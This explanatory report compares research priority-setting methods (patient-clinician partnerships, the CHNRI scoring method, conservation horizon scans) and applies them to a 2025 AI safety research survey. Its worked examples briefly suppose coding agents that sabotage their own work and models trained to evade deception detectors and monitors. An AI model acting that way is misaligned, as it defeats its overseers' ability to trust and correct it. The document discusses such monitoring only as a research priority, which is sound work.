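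Who chooses the question also seems to affect what gets studied. Crowe and colleagues cite a 2003 comparison of trials funded by Britain's main non-commercial funders. When funders mostly responded to researchers' proposals, the trials concentrated on drugs, cancer and heart disease. They covered a much wider range of treatments and conditions when health departments set the priorities and then invited proposals.

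The 18% probably understates the interest in drugs. Crowe and colleagues classed priorities that named no treatment as "other", even when the answer might be a drug, as with the question of which treatments could reduce weight gain in schizophrenia. They also counted mentions, so a small trial had the same weight as a large one. Katherine Cowan, one of the five authors, had co-written the Alliance's original guidebook, so the analysis was not independent of the Alliance.

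Partnerships remove questions that research has already answered, so if researchers have studied drugs heavily, the remaining questions will tend to be about other things. The gap is therefore better evidence of what patients and clinicians would fund next, which is what a funder needs to know, than of whether past drug trials were a mistake.

### What the Top 10s have in common

Crocker and colleagues looked for themes that cut across conditions. They took 515 priorities from 51 UK partnerships that published between 2016 and 2020, and counted a theme only if it appeared in at least three partnerships and wasn't confined to one category of disease. They found 89 themes and subthemes, which they grouped under seven overlapping headings:

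| Heading | Share of the 515 priorities | Partnerships (of 51) |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment and management | 63% | 51 |
| Services and systems | 16% | 31 |
| Causes and prevention | 15% | 30 |
| Quality of life | 14% | 38 |
| Screening and diagnosis | 10% | 26 |
| Social influences and impacts | 8% | 25 |
| Caregivers and families | 6% | 22 |

Only one priority in seven concerns quality of life, but three-quarters of the partnerships included it. Helping people manage their own condition came up in 29 partnerships, and reducing the time to diagnosis in 14. Mental health was a priority in 21 partnerships that weren't about mental health conditions. A funder that reads only the list for its own disease would miss these patterns, and might pay for a study of fatigue in one condition when a joint study could cover six.

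The team began with the classification UK funders use to sort their grants. Three of the seven headings (quality of life, caregivers and families, and social influences) emerged only because patients, carers and others outside academia helped with the analysis. So a classification designed around research activity can hide what the people affected by a problem care about.

### Criticisms and replies

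The people who answer the surveys are not typical. In the first palliative care survey, 80% were women and 89% were white, and the second survey was much the same. Ninety-two people with a life-limiting illness answered the first survey and 61 answered the second, but nobody with such an illness attended the workshop, perhaps because they were too ill. Carers, bereaved relatives and professionals therefore decided the final order. Some of the patients and carers who worked with Crocker and colleagues also noticed that few priorities dealt with the particular concerns of under-represented communities.

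The James Lind Alliance replies that balance between patients and clinicians matters more than how representative each participant is. That is a reasonable aim for a workshop of 20 people, which is too small to represent the public, but it doesn't help people who never hear about the survey. Partnerships can reach these people by seeking them out. A Dutch partnership on childhood arthritis put paper surveys in clinics, which brought in many more people with less education, and ran discussion groups for children aged 10 to 13. The children's two favourite questions both made the final Top 10.

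Another complaint is that merging makes questions too broad. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* (2026) acknowledges that summary questions can lose the detail of the originals. Researchers applying for a grant may struggle to connect a specific study to the priority. Broad questions are also less likely to count as answered, which casts doubt on the evidence check. One of the 79 palliative care questions asked how to improve the quality of end-of-life care in hospital, and it's hard to imagine a review settling that completely. The same team checked the 83 questions from 2015 and found 464 relevant reviews. No question was fully answered, but 20 had partial answers, which is probably the more informative number.

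Merging questions can change their meaning too. In a partnership on scoliosis, a curvature of the spine, one clinician asked whether a particular drug prevents it and another asked about special shorts worn at night by children with cerebral palsy. The partnership's summary question was about the best prevention strategies and listed physiotherapy, orthotics, alternative treatments, diet and exercise, but not the drug. If earlier partnerships merged questions this way, some of the gap that Crowe and colleagues found came from the editing.

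Merging can also add detail. Three people affected by mesothelioma, a cancer usually caused by asbestos, said how much they valued a helpful GP, a hospice nurse and a list of phone numbers. Their comments contributed to a question about weekly telephone support during chemotherapy, although none of them had mentioned chemotherapy or weekly calls.

The Alliance answers that a Top 10 identifies areas for research, and that steering groups should work with funders and researchers afterwards to write precise questions. It also requires partnerships to publish a spreadsheet linking each summary question to the original submissions. These steps would largely meet the objection if everyone did them well. But Crocker, Ogden and Moore (2023), in *Priorities for Health and Care Research*, examined what 101 completed partnerships had made public and found that plain-language explanations and examples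 of the original submissions were often missing.

Few people have studied whether the method works as intended. For *Recommendations from a James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership*, Jongsma, van Seventer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 30 people involved in the childhood arthritis project, partly because most publications discuss the resulting lists and not how groups arrive at them.

### What would change in an AI safety exercise

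O'Brien and colleagues fixed their list of research areas before the survey opened, so the panel couldn't rate the areas that respondents proposed. A partnership would instead start by asking people who rely on safety research about decisions they couldn't make with confidence. Someone who has to approve a model for release might ask how much they can infer about a year of public use from two weeks of red-teaming that found no problems. That question cuts across several research areas, and researchers drawing up a list could easily leave it out.

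An evidence check would require narrower questions. A checker could look up whether a particular method for detecting deception still works after developers have trained a model to evade it, but "interpretability" is too broad to look up. The check would keep a panel from voting for settled questions and show where an answer exists but hasn't reached the people who need it. When the dementia partnership found such cases, it passed them to a charity's communications team. In AI safety, the checker would miss whatever companies keep private, and a three-year-old review would usually be too old to be useful.

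The limit on researchers' votes would change the most. Under the Alliance's rule, nearly everyone O'Brien and colleagues invited would lose their vote. The rule works in medicine because partnerships ask only which questions matter most, not how much progress $10 million would buy, which is a technical judgment that patients aren't equipped to make. An AI safety exercise that needs both ratings could have people who use the research rate importance and have researchers rate tractability, except in their own areas. Gekker and colleagues already had separate groups score importance and effort.

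Even a partial version of the rule would need a bigger panel. The 2025 survey averaged 5.2 ratings per area, so removing everyone who works in an area might leave only one or two ratings. Equal weighting between groups would also need a bigger panel. If government were its own group, its single respondent would count as much as all the academics combined.

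## The CHNRI method: many experts score many ideas

Researchers do most of the work in the CHNRI method. They propose the research ideas and then score them all against the same criteria, whereas the James Lind Alliance keeps researchers from voting. The name comes from the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative, which began as a project of the Global Forum for Health Research in Geneva. In 2005 the World Bank paid the initiative to develop a way of choosing between investments in child health research, and Igor Rudan of the University of Edinburgh led the work. Use of the method spread quickly. Yoshida (2016), in *Approaches, tools and methods used for setting priorities in health research*, found 165 priority-setting studies from 2001 to 2014. Of these, 26% used CHNRI, 24% the Delphi method and 8% the James Lind Alliance's method.

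### Who does what

Rudan, Gibson and colleagues published the method's guidelines in 2008 in *Setting Priorities in Global Child Health Research Investments*. They treat research as an investment whose profit is a future reduction in disease. The risk is that a study finds nothing useful, or that the resulting treatment never reaches the people who need it. Three groups share the job of judging these risks.

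- **Managers**, a small team representing the funders, set the context: whose health the research should improve, which diseases count, how soon results should arrive and how much risk the funders will accept. They also choose the criteria.
- **Experts** propose ideas and score them.
- **Stakeholders**, such as patients, health workers and taxpayers, decide how much each criterion matters. They don't score the ideas, because Rudan and colleagues thought most of them would lack the technical knowledge.

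The managers' choices can shape the result before anyone scores anything. Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues (2017), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, found that 37 of the first 50 exercises were aimed at an impact within ten years. Such a deadline favours research on getting existing treatments to more people. Rudan and colleagues think that for a less deadly problem, a limit of 20 or 30 years would have moved the priorities towards new treatments and basic science.

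Managers can keep the list of ideas broad by sorting them into four types, which Rudan calls the four Ds. Description research measures a health problem and its causes, delivery research looks for ways to use existing treatments better, development research improves those treatments, and discovery research looks for new ones. Ideas also come in three sizes. A research avenue is a whole field, a research option is a programme of three to five years, and a research question could be the title of a single paper. Exercises usually score options or questions, because nobody can judge whether a study would "answer" a whole field. Most of the 105 areas in the 2025 AI safety survey are closer to avenues.

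In a typical exercise, the managers write to many researchers, who each send in a few ideas. The managers merge the duplicates and cut the list to 200 or fewer. Before scoring starts, experts reread every idea to check that it is clear what new knowledge the idea would produce and how that knowledge could reduce disease.

### Five criteria and fifteen questions

The standard criteria roughly follow this path, with fairness added at the end:

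| Criterion | What the experts judge |
|---|---|
| Answerability | Whether researchers could design an ethical study that answers the question |
| Effectiveness | Whether the resulting treatment or programme would work |
| Deliverability | Whether it would be practical, affordable and sustainable where people need it |
| Maximum potential for disease burden reduction | How much disease it could remove if it succeeded |
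| Effect on equity | Whether it would help the worst-off and narrow the gap in health |

Experts answer three yes/no questions for each criterion. For disease burden, they judge whether success could reduce it by at least 5%, 10% and 15%. An expert who expects a 12% reduction answers yes, yes and no, so yes/no answers can record a rough quantity.

A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. Experts who know the subject but can't decide enter 0.5, and those who don't know enough leave a blank. The managers then calculate:

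criterion score = sum of informed answers ÷ number of informed answers

In an example from the guidelines, three experts each answer three questions about one idea. They give six yeses, two noes and one blank. The score leaves out the blank, so it is 6 ÷ 8 = 75%. Counting the blank as a no would have lowered the score to 67% because one expert didn't know enough to answer.

Rudan and colleagues describe the result as a measure of "collective optimism", which is different from a probability. Suppose every expert thinks a treatment has a 55% chance of working, and each therefore answers yes. The idea scores 100% for effectiveness, even though every expert thinks the treatment has a 45% chance of failing.

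### Combining the scores

The overall result for an idea is its research priority score. If all the criteria matter equally, this is the simple average of the criterion scores. The guidelines give an example with scores of 60, 80, 70, 60 and 80%:

(60 + 80 + 70 + 60 + 80) ÷ 5 = 70%

Stakeholders can change this in two ways. They can divide an imaginary $100 between the criteria to show how much each one matters, and they can set a threshold, or minimum score, for each. The managers average the stakeholders' answers and calculate:

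research priority score = sum of (weight × criterion score) ÷ sum of weights

Here is the same example with the published weights and thresholds, taking the criteria in their usual order:

| Criterion | Score | Threshold | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability | 60% | 50% | 15 | 9.0 |
| Effectiveness | 80% | 50% | 15 | 12.0 |
| Deliverability | 70% | 40% | 15 | 10.5 |
| Disease burden | 60% | 20% | 30 | 18.0 |
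| Equity | 80% | 60% | 25 | 20.0 |
| **Total** | | | **100** | **69.5%** |

The idea passes all five thresholds, with a weighted score of 69.5%. If it had scored 55% for equity, its weighted score would have fallen only to 63.25%, which might still beat most of the list, but it would have missed the 60% equity threshold and dropped out.

A threshold can exclude an idea whose average hides a very low score on one criterion. An idea that scores 95% on four criteria and 10% for deliverability averages 78%, so it beats one that scores 70% on all five, even though the experts doubt that it would ever reach patients. Any deliverability threshold above 10% would remove it. Multiplying the ratings, as O'Brien and colleagues did, also makes a single weak rating lower the total more than averaging does.

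The research priority score also leaves out the cost of the research, unless the managers add cost as a criterion. For funders who already have a portfolio, Rudan and colleagues suggest working out what each idea costs and choosing the set with the highest total score for the budget. This can go wrong because the scores measure agreement, not the size of the benefit. Suppose a funder with $10 million can fund either one $10 million idea that scores 80% or two $5 million ideas that score 45% each. Under this rule, the funder would choose the pair, which totals 90, even though the experts gave each of those ideas more noes than yeses.

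### Most exercises left the stakeholders out

The stakeholders' part of the method has rarely worked as planned. Yoshida, Wazny and colleagues found that 38 of the first 50 exercises skipped it. Five of the other 12 reused the results of a single internet survey from 2006. The remaining seven recruited their own stakeholders, usually 20 to 70 people, many of them researchers, clinicians or officials.

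A threshold can express a strong moral view. In South Africa, for example, stakeholders worried about inequality could insist on at least 80% for equity. This would admit an idea with 90% for equity and 50–70% on everything else, but exclude one with 60% for equity and 80–90% on everything else. In practice, stakeholders have typically set thresholds of 25–30%, which almost every idea passed. Yoshida and colleagues blame poor explanations, and add that it is very hard to say how much "collective optimism" an idea should need.

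The weights made little difference either. In some exercises, stakeholders ranked the five criteria instead of dividing up $100. To get each criterion's weight, the managers divided 3 (the average rank if all five mattered equally) by the criterion's average rank. A criterion with an average rank of 2.47 gets a weight of 3 ÷ 2.47 = 1.21, so it counts for 21% more than under equal weighting. South African stakeholders gave equity 30% more weight and answerability 19% less, but the top 20 ideas stayed the same. The top 15 also stayed the same after weighting in an exercise on animal-borne diseases in India.

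In the worked example, disease burden had twice the weight of three other criteria, but weighting moved the total by only half a point because the idea scored low on one of the two heaviest criteria and high on the other. Weights change the order only when ideas do well on different criteria. If experts tend to score an idea high or low on every criterion, no reasonable set of weights will move it far in the ranking.

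Yoshida and colleagues think it is too early to conclude that stakeholders don't matter, because so few exercises involved them properly. They wanted much larger stakeholder groups, and Wazny, Ravenscroft and colleagues recruited one through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. They paid 1,051 people from 73 countries $1.75 each to rate the importance of 15 criteria. The ratings differed by region for 13 criteria, and between people with and without a health background for 11. The sample was still far from representative of the world's population, as 66% were men and 73% lived in urban areas.

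The five standard criteria all had average ratings between 4.32 and 4.42 out of 5. Dividing each rating by the average of all five gives weights between 0.99 and 1.01, which is almost the same as having no weights. The James Lind Alliance warns about this weakness of rating scales. Asking people to divide $100 among the criteria avoids it by forcing them to choose.

### The first 50 exercises, and the next 150

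In the first national exercise, *Setting Priorities in Child Health Research Investments for South Africa* (Tomlinson, Chopra and colleagues, 2007), six experts scored 63 ideas. Later exercises were usually bigger. According to the 2017 review by Rudan and colleagues, the first 50 exercises contacted nearly 5,000 people, and more than 3,000 of them sent in about 10,000 ideas, slightly over half of which were redundant. In total, 2,403 people scored 4,282 ideas, an average of 48 scorers and 86 ideas per exercise.

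About half of the 50 were about child deaths, but eight covered mental health and others covered dementia, disability and education. In *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, Rudan (2025) counts more than 200 published exercises. The largest he describes is from India, where 498 experts supplied ideas and 893 scored them. The World Health Organization (WHO) still uses the method, most recently in *WHO global research priorities for traditional, complementary, and integrative (TCI) medicine* (2025), which also compared the experts' priorities with those of language models.

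Only a third of the first 50 exercises kept the five original criteria. Most of the rest replaced some or added new ones, such as low cost or acceptability, and one exercise used 13 criteria. Rudan and colleagues welcome this flexibility, which is reasonable, since a criterion like reducing disease burden doesn't apply to a study of school systems. But readers can't compare scores between exercises that used different criteria.

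Some patterns still appeared across the 50. Research measuring a health problem and its causes came first when the problem was poorly understood, and research on delivery usually did when effective treatments existed but weren't reaching people. The 2025 AI safety survey is closer to the first case. Nine of its top 15 areas concern evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, while O'Brien and colleagues found traditional machine learning theory near the bottom. This might be because the field still can't measure the dangers it wants to reduce. Another possible reason is the survey's two-year limit, which is much shorter than CHNRI's usual ten years and leaves theory little time to produce results.

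### How the AI safety survey differs

O'Brien and colleagues decided the list of areas themselves, and acknowledge that choosing which expert suggestions to accept could have introduced selection bias. A CHNRI team would normally have asked the invited researchers for ideas before asking anyone to score them. Some health teams also skip this step. For *Research Priorities to Improve the Management of Acute Malnutrition in Infants* (Angood, McGrath and colleagues, 2015), the organisers drew up all 60 questions themselves from earlier publications, meetings and discussions.

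CHNRI experts also go through the whole list, leaving blanks where they aren't informed, while respondents to the AI survey saw only the categories they had picked. Showing everyone the whole list gives each idea far more scorers, but it is a lot of work. With the average 86 ideas and all 15 questions, an expert has 1,290 answers to give. For 105 areas it would be 1,575, which would take more than four hours at ten seconds each, and busy researchers may not finish.

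O'Brien and colleagues also used two criteria instead of five. A few health teams have done much the same. *Health research prioritization in Somalia* describes an exercise based on CHNRI in which people scored each question from 1 to 9 for importance and feasibility, and the team averaged the two scores. Using two criteria is quicker, but a low score gives less information about what is wrong with the idea.

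Nobody weighted the criteria in the AI survey, though weights could have changed the ranking. Access control scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, while control mechanisms for untrusted models scored 4.00 and 4.25. A simple average ranks control mechanisms higher, as the promise score did. But access control would rank higher in a weighted average if stakeholders gave importance more than twice the weight of tractability. A government planning a large security programme might well choose such weights.

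### Scoring an AI safety idea

Take the survey's area on overseeing and monitoring AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The area is too broad to score with CHNRI questions, so an expert would have to propose something narrower. One possibility is to build a monitor that detects when a coding agent is sabotaging its own work, and to test it on agents trained to avoid detection. The questions below are invented, but follow the CHNRI pattern:

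| Criterion | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|
| Answerability | 1. Does the proposal define sabotage and success clearly? 2. Could a team finish within two years for $10 million? 3. Could it do so without making agents in real use better at evading monitors? |
| Effectiveness | 1. Would the monitor catch most sabotage in tests? 2. Would it catch most sabotage in real use? 3. Is there good evidence for these answers? |
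| Adoption | 1. Could companies add it without redesigning their products? 2. Would it be cheap and fast enough to leave switched on? 3. Would companies keep using it under commercial pressure? |
| Harm reduction | If it worked and companies used it widely, would it prevent: 1. at least 5% of severe harm from AI agents? 2. at least 10%? 3. at least 15%? |
| Fairness | 1. Would sabotage mostly hurt people who had no say in using the agents? 2. Would the monitor protect them? 3. Could small companies and poorer countries afford it? |

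Suppose four experts score the idea. Their answers on answerability, also invented, look like this:

| Question | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear definitions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2. Time and money | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Safe to carry out | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | blank |

The answers add up to 9, and 11 of the 12 are informed, so answerability scores 9 ÷ 11 = 82%. The other criteria work the same way. The last two columns contain weights and thresholds from an imaginary group of stakeholders:

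| Criterion (invented data) | Sum ÷ informed answers | Score | Weight | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability | 9 ÷ 11 | 82% | 10 | 40% |
| Effectiveness | 5.5 ÷ 11 | 50% | 20 | 40% |
| Adoption | 3.5 ÷ 10 | 35% | 25 | 40% |
| Harm reduction | 7.5 ÷ 10 | 75% | 35 | 40% |
| Fairness | 6 ÷ 9 | 67% | 10 | 40% |

The simple average is 62% and the weighted score is 60%, but the idea fails the threshold for adoption. The experts think a team could build the monitor and that it could prevent a lot of harm, but they doubt companies would use it. A funder could respond by paying for research on cheaper monitors instead. The 2025 survey couldn't have revealed this problem, because respondents had to rate its importance statement on the assumption that someone would put the solutions into practice.

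The questions about harm reduction are the weakest part of the example. Experts on childhood pneumonia can start from estimates of how many children die of it. No comparable estimate exists for severe harm from AI agents, so two experts who both answer "at least 10%" may have very different amounts of harm in mind.

### The inventor's praise and the method's biases

Much of the published praise for CHNRI comes from Rudan. He was first author on the guidelines and on the review of the first 50 exercises, and sole author of the 2025 history. He is also co-editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Global Health*, which published both the review and the history, and he co-supervised the main evaluation of the method, a doctoral thesis by Sachiyo Yoshida. He discloses the editorship, and these ties don't make the claims false, but they are a reason to check each one.

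Rudan calls the method transparent, democratic, inclusive, flexible, simple and cheap, among other things. The claim of transparency is well supported, because anyone with the answers can recalculate the scores. Inclusiveness is harder to defend, because three-quarters of the first 50 exercises left out the stakeholders. He also argues that the method discriminates well between ideas, because final scores typically run from just above 90% to below 20%. That spread shows that the experts prefer some ideas to others, but neither it nor the method's popularity shows that they prefer the right ones.

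He and his colleagues admit that the people who agree to take part may differ from those who don't, and response rates are typically between 30% and 70%. They also warn that a few managers merge and reword the ideas, and that a question's wording or breadth can affect its scores. Unlike a priority setting partnership, CHNRI has no formal check that a question is still unanswered.

Experts may also favour their own work. Yoshida (2019), in *Evaluation of the CHNRI Process for Setting Health Research Priorities*, found substantial potential for this bias, because people choose whether to take part and may have a personal interest in research already under way. Rudan answers that each person contributes only a small part of the total. With 48 scorers, one expert can move a score by about two points, so no individual can rig the ranking.

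A large group of researchers with the same interest could still skew the scores. Suppose a third of the panel works on interpretability, roughly its share of AI safety papers, and these 16 people answer yes to every question about it. If the other 32 split evenly, interpretability scores 67% instead of 50%. This can happen without dishonesty, since people usually choose a field because they think it matters. Adding more scorers won't help if they come from the same fields in the same proportions.

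The first bias Rudan and colleagues mention is that good ideas may never reach the list, while ideas that get a lot of press are more likely to. This is more serious than a scoring error, which managers can correct by recruiting more experts or changing the weights. Those corrections don't help an idea that nobody proposed, because it was never scored.

Rudan replies that as managers invite more experts, each newcomer is less likely to suggest an idea that isn't already on the list. A small field quickly reaches the point where new experts add few new ideas, while a broad one may need several hundred people. The high rate of duplicates in the first 50 exercises fits his account. But duplicates show only that the invited experts are repeating one another, which is likely if they trained in the same departments and read the same journals. An exercise could collect many duplicates and still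 miss what a nurse, or an engineer who runs AI agents every day, would have suggested first.

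## Horizon scans and priority questions in conservation science

In a horizon scan, conservation scientists search for little-known developments that are likely to matter in the coming years and that an ordinary panel might never propose. William Sutherland, a zoologist at the University of Cambridge, has led one every year since 2009. Participants have to look beyond their own work, and issues that everyone already worries about get low scores.

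Biofuels prompted the first horizon scan. In 2006 President George Bush announced a programme to introduce them, and the European Union then adopted similar policies. Conservationists hadn't discussed the environmental harms, which became apparent only much later. Sutherland and Ockendon, in *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019), recall thinking that their field could have anticipated the problem if anyone had been looking. According to Sutherland, Clout and colleagues in *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*, conservationists had at least three chances to do so: when researchers developed the technology decades earlier, when commercial production began, and when biofuels started to attract advocates.

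### How the annual scan works

Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues describe each stage of the seventeenth scan in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*. The 26 participants were scientists, practitioners and policymakers. Each submitted two to five issues that were largely unknown and might affect conservation in the next five to ten years. To find them, participants canvassed their networks by email, on social media and in conversation. They consulted about 700 people, more than a tenth of them from outside Europe, North America, Australia, New Zealand and Japan.

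This produced 96 issues. The organisers removed six about shifts in funding, which were already happening and widely discussed, and merged duplicates to leave 88. Each participant then privately scored all 88 from 1 to 1,000. The organisers sent out the list in three orders so that scorers wouldn't all be tired when they reached the same issues.

The score combines novelty and impact. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* scored issues from 1 (well known, or obscure but unlikely to have much effect) to 1,000 (poorly known and likely to have substantial effects). An important but well-known issue such as deforestation would therefore score close to 1, as would a trivial one, so these scores are unsuitable for dividing a research budget.

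The organisers turned each person's scores into ranks from 1 to 88 so that someone who used the whole scale would not have more influence than someone who scored everything between 400 and 600. They then drew up a shortlist, leaving out one issue that raised ethical concerns, one from an earlier scan, and three that were too familiar because over 55% of participants had heard of them. Participants could restore an issue that was well known or had ranked too low, and they restored one. That left 35 issues to discuss.

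Before the workshop, each participant researched four or five issues submitted by others, so about three people checked each issue. Organisers usually assign each issue to people who aren't experts in the subject, hoping they will have fewer preconceptions. These checkers look for evidence on both sides and ask whether the issue is new or an old one repackaged. The group discussed each issue in September 2025, and everyone scored it again in private straight afterwards. The 15 issues with the best median ranks went into the published paper.

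The procedure has changed since the first scan:

| | 2010 scan | 2026 scan |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 26 |
| Issues submitted | 61 | 96 |
| Scoring scale | 1 to 10 | 1 to 1,000 |
| Issues discussed | 41 | 35 |
| People checking each issue | 2 | about 3 |
| Final choice based on | mean score | median rank |
| Issues published | 15 | 15 |

Sutherland and Ockendon say that they switched from means to medians to reduce bias. Suppose five people rank an issue 3rd, 4th, 5th, 6th and 80th. Its mean rank is 19.6, but its median is 5, so one hostile scorer can't push it far down the list. Medians also have a drawback in a search for obscure threats, because the few people who understand an issue may be the only ones who see its importance. An issue ranked 1st, 1st, 40th, 45th and 50th has a median of 40, so it places below one that everybody ranks 30th. The discussion gives the two people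 who ranked it first a chance to persuade the others before the final vote.

The 2026 list includes some issues that few conservationists would have put in a survey of research priorities. Military drones in Ukraine trail kilometres of fibre-optic cable to avoid jamming, and the abandoned cable can kill birds and mammals. Weight-loss drugs may reduce demand for beef and therefore for pasture. Biologists are making mirror-image versions of natural molecules, which could be useful in medicine but might eventually lead to mirror-image cells that evade immune systems.

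The budget for all this was only £9,000 a year in 2019, and the organisers often spent less. £9,000 is £360 for each of the 25 participants, so they must be donating most of their time. Paying them for several months of part-time searching would require a much larger budget.

Sutherland and Ockendon say that specific issues work best. Their example is lionfish invading the Atlantic, which is easier to respond to than a general question that many people have already heard of. Breadth can also distort the scores. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* warns that a topic like "regulation of bioengineering" contains many smaller issues, so it typically scores higher than any one of them. The same problem affects the 105 research areas in the 2025 AI safety survey, which differ a good deal in breadth.

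### The first scan, ten years later

In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) revisited the 15 topics from the first scan. They judged that five, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones to monitor the environment, had become widely known and had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged.

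For each topic, they wrote a short review of developments, counted how often scientific papers and news stories mentioned it before and after the scan, and used a Delphi-style process to score how much its importance had changed. The counts are the most objective part because anyone can repeat them, but they measure attention, and a topic can get a lot of news coverage without having much effect on wildlife.

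Sutherland and colleagues also compared surveys of conservation organisations from 2010 and 2018. In 2010, about three-quarters of the organisations hadn't heard of microplastic pollution and about half hadn't heard of synthetic meat, which is good evidence that the panel had found then-obscure topics. By 2018 awareness had grown, but the share of organisations working on a topic had risen for only nine of the 15 topics and fallen for the other six.

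Eight of the nine reviewers had co-written the first scan, and the ninth, Nancy Ockendon, had helped to organise the tenth, so they were judging their own work or a colleague's. Sutherland and Ockendon wrote in their blog post that almost all the issues had increased in importance. That summary is generous, because four of the 15 had low effects or hadn't emerged, though the full review does report these numbers.

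Across ten years of scans, the reviewers found little evidence that the topics chosen reflected the participants' own expertise, a common worry about expert panels. The novelty rule may partly explain this, because specialists' favourite subjects are often well known. Having outsiders check each issue probably helps too.

The 11 topics out of 15 shouldn't be treated as a forecasting score, because the first scan's stated aim was to spot issues early enough for people to study and respond to them, not to predict the future. A threat with a one in five chance of becoming serious might well deserve a place on the list, even though four times out of five it would look like a mistake ten years later.

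A topic may also fail to emerge because somebody dealt with it. The 2016 scan drew attention to the risk of unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean as the ice melts. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 prevents such fishing for at least 16 years. Sutherland and colleagues say it's impossible to tell whether a scan affected an issue's outcome, so they can't claim the agreement as a success. But it would also be wrong to count the absence of a fishing rush as a failure of the scan.

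The review covered only the published topics, so it did not measure what the panel missed. If 20 surprises changed conservation between 2010 and 2019, a panel that identified five of them would look as good in this review as if there had been only five surprises and it had identified them all. To measure the misses, someone would have to list the important surprises without looking at the scans, then check how many the panel had published or at least considered.

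It's also unclear how well a simpler method would have done. Of the 61 issues submitted in 2009, 46 didn't make the final list, and these offer an easy comparison. Suppose reviewers found that five of the 46 had also had widespread effects. That would be 11%, against 33% for the published issues, which would suggest that the scoring and discussion had picked the better candidates. If 15 of the 46 had had such effects, the rate would be 33% in both groups, which would suggest that choosing issues at random would have worked as well.

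That comparison would test the selection of issues but not the search for them. The search could be tested against software that looks for sudden growth in the use of certain terms. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* describes the trade-off between the two methods. Automated searches are systematic and cover a lot of material, but people have to choose the keywords and filter the results. Experts can find information that isn't online yet and issues that don't yet have a name. Running both methods in the same year and comparing their lists a decade later would show whether experts are worth the effort of consulting them.

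Language models may change this comparison. In the 2026 scan, the organisers found that two submitted issues had been prepared with generative AI. They gave both extra scrutiny, and neither reached the final 15. Two issues are too few to show whether a model can do this job, and the extra scrutiny makes the result harder to interpret.

Some evidence from outside conservation suggests that Delphi panels can anticipate developments. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites a review of a long-term Delphi study in the health sector, which proved accurate on 14 of 18 issues. It also acknowledges the criticism that the technique can create unjustified confidence in subjective judgements. A health forecast with a clear outcome is easier to score than a broad horizon issue, as one of the conservation panel's own topics shows.

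In *A Horizon Scan of Global Conservation Issues for 2016*, Sutherland, Broad and colleagues included artificial superintelligence among their 15 topics. Ten years later, the 2026 team said it had developed rapidly, but most of their examples were of AI doing tasks such as identifying species, processing sound recordings and making maps. These are real effects of AI on conservation, but they don't require superintelligence. If reviewers can count any development in the same general area, a vaguely worded topic will nearly always seem to have come true.

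### One hundred questions

Sutherland also led a different kind of exercise, in which conservationists listed 100 questions whose answers would do the most for the world's biodiversity. Unlike horizon scan topics, the questions didn't have to be new, so how to protect a river from pollution could qualify if it was important and unanswered. Representatives of conservation organisations and universities, mostly based in Western Europe and North America, chose the questions in 2008 through discussion and voting. They grouped the questions into 12 themes, such as climate change, protected areas and freshwater ecosystems.

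The format became popular. In *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, Jucker, Wintle and colleagues counted 229 papers that had cited the list by July 2016. Of these, 70 cited it to justify research on a particular topic, 104 cited it to support a general statement that conserving biodiversity matters, and another 32 were compiling lists of their own.

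Jucker and colleagues wanted to know which questions were still important and which researchers had neglected. They asked 222 conservation scientists and practitioners to rate ten randomly chosen questions each, which gave about 22 ratings per question. Respondents scored each question's relevance from 1 to 10, with high scores for questions whose answers would have a large impact on global conservation. They also scored how familiar they were with each topic.

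To measure effort, the team counted review papers, which summarise existing studies on a subject. Its keyword searches returned 23,611 reviews published since the start of 2009. Where a question had more than 100 reviews, the team sampled 100 at random. It checked 6,934 titles and abstracts in all, judged 2,142 of them relevant, and estimated that the average question had 53 relevant reviews.

Review papers are a convenient proxy for the volume of published research because there are fewer of them to read. A preliminary check supports this use, as the number of reviews a search returned had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of original studies. But the count leaves out books, reports by conservation groups and the money spent, and the searches could miss relevant papers that didn't mention conservation. The count also doesn't show whether anyone answered the question, since many reviews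 might all conclude that the answer is unknown. Evidence and gap maps, which are grids of existing studies, show research effort in more detail.

The correlation between relevance and effort was positive but weak, at 0.29, so differences in relevance account for only about 8% of the variation in effort. Jucker and colleagues identified 21 knowledge gaps, which they defined as questions in the upper half for relevance and the lower half for effort. Many were about fresh water, how society shapes people's relationship with nature, and the effects of conservation projects themselves. In the previous five years, researchers had published 72% more papers on conserving marine biodiversity than on conserving freshwater biodiversity.

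The figure of 21 is less worrying than it sounds, because splitting both lists in half would put about 25 of the 100 questions in this group by chance if effort were unrelated to relevance. Some questions would qualify even in a generously funded field, since half of any list has below-median effort. The list of neglected questions is more useful to a funder than the count.

Even the names depend on the ratings, and people tended to give higher relevance scores to topics they knew well. The theme on technological change, which included nanotechnology and genetically modified organisms, scored by far the lowest for both familiarity and relevance. Jucker and colleagues suggest that respondents rated it low because they didn't know the subject, and doubt that conservationists think technology has little to offer. They gave more weight to people who were familiar with a question, assuming they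 are better judges. That could have made the bias worse, although the unweighted results were almost identical.

This bias could keep a field working on its existing topics. Researchers work on what seems important, then new researchers become familiar with that work and rate it as important too. Jucker and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was happening or whether researchers were sensibly concentrating on the most pressing problems, because both would produce a positive correlation between relevance and effort.

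Horizon scans, by contrast, reward unfamiliarity. Technology came last in the relevance survey, but three of the 15 issues in the 2026 scan build on AI: tiny low-power models for use in remote places, optical computer chips, and detailed simulations of real systems. Organisers have to enforce the novelty rule because participants drift towards issues that are important but already well known. A scan also can't include issues the panel never hears about, and Sutherland and Ockendon said in 2019 that they had particularly struggled to find people with a good grasp of the wide range of new technologies.

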